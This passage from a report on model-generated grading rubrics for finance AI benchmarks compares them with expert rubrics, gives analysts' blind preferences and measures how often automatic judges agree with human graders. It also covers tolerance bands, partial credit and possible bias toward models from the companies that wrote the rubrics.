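| BigFinanceBench | 50 | 0.62 | 19.0 points | 60.8% | 32.5% |
| FrontierFinance | 48 | 0.51 | 22.2 points | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Finance Agent v2 | 27 | 0.68 | 19.2 points | 80.8% | 46.4% |

The generated rubrics rank answers roughly as the experts' rubrics do, but the scores differ by about 20 points, which is far too much for them to be interchangeable. On tau, FinAutoRubric clearly led most other generators only on BigFinanceBench. The reviews seem to matter, since the matched share on that benchmark fell to 41.9% without them.

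Lower agreement with the experts is not always a fault, because the experts make mistakes too. Lee and colleagues therefore had three of their own firm's analysts compare the two rubrics for each of 45 questions without knowing the source of either. They list errors in three of the 45 expert rubrics. The flawed QVC rubric was also among the 45, which brings the total to at least four. One of the three they list stated that two Intel divisions' revenue had fallen in 2024, when both had grown.

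| Analyst | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 0 | 15 to 0 | 9 to 5 |
| B | 11 to 3 | 13 to 2 | 10 to 5 |
| C | 6 to 6 | 14 to 0 | 14 to 0 |

Each cell counts how often the analyst preferred the generated rubric, then how often the analyst preferred the expert one, leaving out seven ties. Overall, the analysts preferred the generated rubric 107 to 21, but they work for the company that built the system and may share the company's taste in rubrics. All three gave the same verdict on only 23 questions, and they favored FinAutoRubric on all 23.

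### What should earn points

Much of the analysts' disagreement was about what deserves credit. Analyst A wanted rubrics that stayed close to the question and put most of the weight on the final answer. Analyst B objected that FinAutoRubric would give an agent 12.4 points for finding only the starting revenues of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, two security software companies, without calculating any growth. The expert rubric would have given it nothing. Analyst C preferred credit for every step. On the Texas Roadhouse question, C chose the expert rubric because the generated one "can't show which quarter went wrong."

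As with BigFinanceBench's rubric scores, credit for steps is more useful to someone who has to check the work than to a manager who only needs the final number. All three analysts did agree that a minor part of a question should not get a large share of the points. In a question mostly about how a share price reacted to a new chief executive, FinAutoRubric gave half of the points to the executive's name and start date.

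They also disagreed about tolerance bands. C liked FinAutoRubric's usual 1% tolerance, which many expert rubrics lack, but A thought it was too wide for questions about how many days a retailer holds its inventory. A 52-week year has 364 days, so an agent that wrongly uses 365 is off by only 0.3% and passes. Without a band, though, a strict judge can fail a good answer. One expert rubric gives the difference between two of Kraft Heinz's profit margins as 42.17 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and an analyst would probably write 42.

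C also noticed that neither kind of rubric gives credit for a correct step that starts from an earlier wrong figure. On BigFinanceBench's Udemy question, an agent that used a renewal rate of 93% instead of 97% earned 6 of 32 points. If every later step counted as correct, the agent would lose only the 3 points for the rate:

29 / 32 = 91%

That is generous to an answer that reports shrinking revenue when the right answer is growth. Crediting the intermediate steps but not the final figure would produce 19 / 32, or 59%, which seems fairer. But the judge would have to recalculate each step from the agent's own numbers, which adds work and chances for error.

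### One standard for everyone, or one for each firm

Lee and colleagues argue that no public rubric can suit every institution, because firms differ in their compliance rules, the data they license, and what they consider material or admissible as evidence. For Harrow Tools, the invented manufacturer, a lender that treats the sale of customer invoices as borrowing would expect a dividend cover of 1.0, while a fund that follows the reported cash flow would expect 1.3. With FinAutoRubric, each firm could write its preference into the guidance and get rubrics to match.

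The argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. Lee and colleagues used one set of guidance throughout and checked only that the rubrics followed it.

Separate standards also make scores hard to compare. If two vendors each report 80% on rubrics based on different guidance, a buyer can't tell which system is better. A vendor that writes its own guidance may also reward what its product already does well. Much of an answer key doesn't depend on the institution. For example, QVC's debt on September 30, 2025 is the same for every reader. Firms could share a key for such facts and choose their own weights and definitions.

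Rubrics written by models may also favor newer models from the same companies. Lee and colleagues also released 100 questions with generated rubrics, on which GPT-6 Astra scored highest with 77.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 71.6% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 71.2%. The top two models come from the companies whose older models wrote and reviewed the rubrics, and the researchers acknowledge that similarities between the models may have helped them.

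The checks can also miss a misread question. In a BigFinanceBench question about the restaurant chain Chipotle, the assumed increase applies only to newly opened restaurants, but the generated rubric applied it to all of them. The reviewing model checked the rubric against the same misreading and approved it. An answer with the wrong scope then scored 55 points, while the answer it was adapted from scored zero. Models may also overlook the same things when writing rubrics as when answering questions. No frontier model found the $1.25 million saving from a later closing date in the DeepFinance task, so a model might well have left it out of the rubric too.

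### How often automatic graders agree with people

Even a sound answer key is useful only if the judge applies it correctly. Model judges agreed with human marks about 90% of the time on Fin-RATE and SECQUE, but in both cases the researchers had tuned the scoring to match those marks. Lee and colleagues tested the rubrics and judges together on ten finance tasks from another benchmark, ProfBench, where experts had already graded three answers per task. With FinAutoRubric's rubrics, the judges ranked 22 of 26 pairs of answers (85%) in the same order as the experts. With rubrics from the next best generator, they matched the experts on 20 pairs, so the test is too small to show which generator is better.

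Kim and Huang checked by hand the 524 answers their judge had marked wrong across eight setups with database access, and found that 13 of them had been marked wrong by mistake. They did not check the 3,476 answers the judge had marked right, so the rate at which it passed wrong answers is unknown.

FinanceBench's public files include 2,400 answers that people graded. Tesseract Academy used them to test a much simpler check, which looks for an answer's figure on the cited page. Among the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, the check flagged 57% of the ones people had marked wrong. But more than half of the answers it flagged were right, and it often flagged these because their figure was a calculated ratio that no page contains. When the check searched the whole filing instead, it flagged only 4% of the wrong answers. A typical filing contains 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the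 cited page, so a wrong figure usually appears somewhere in the filing.
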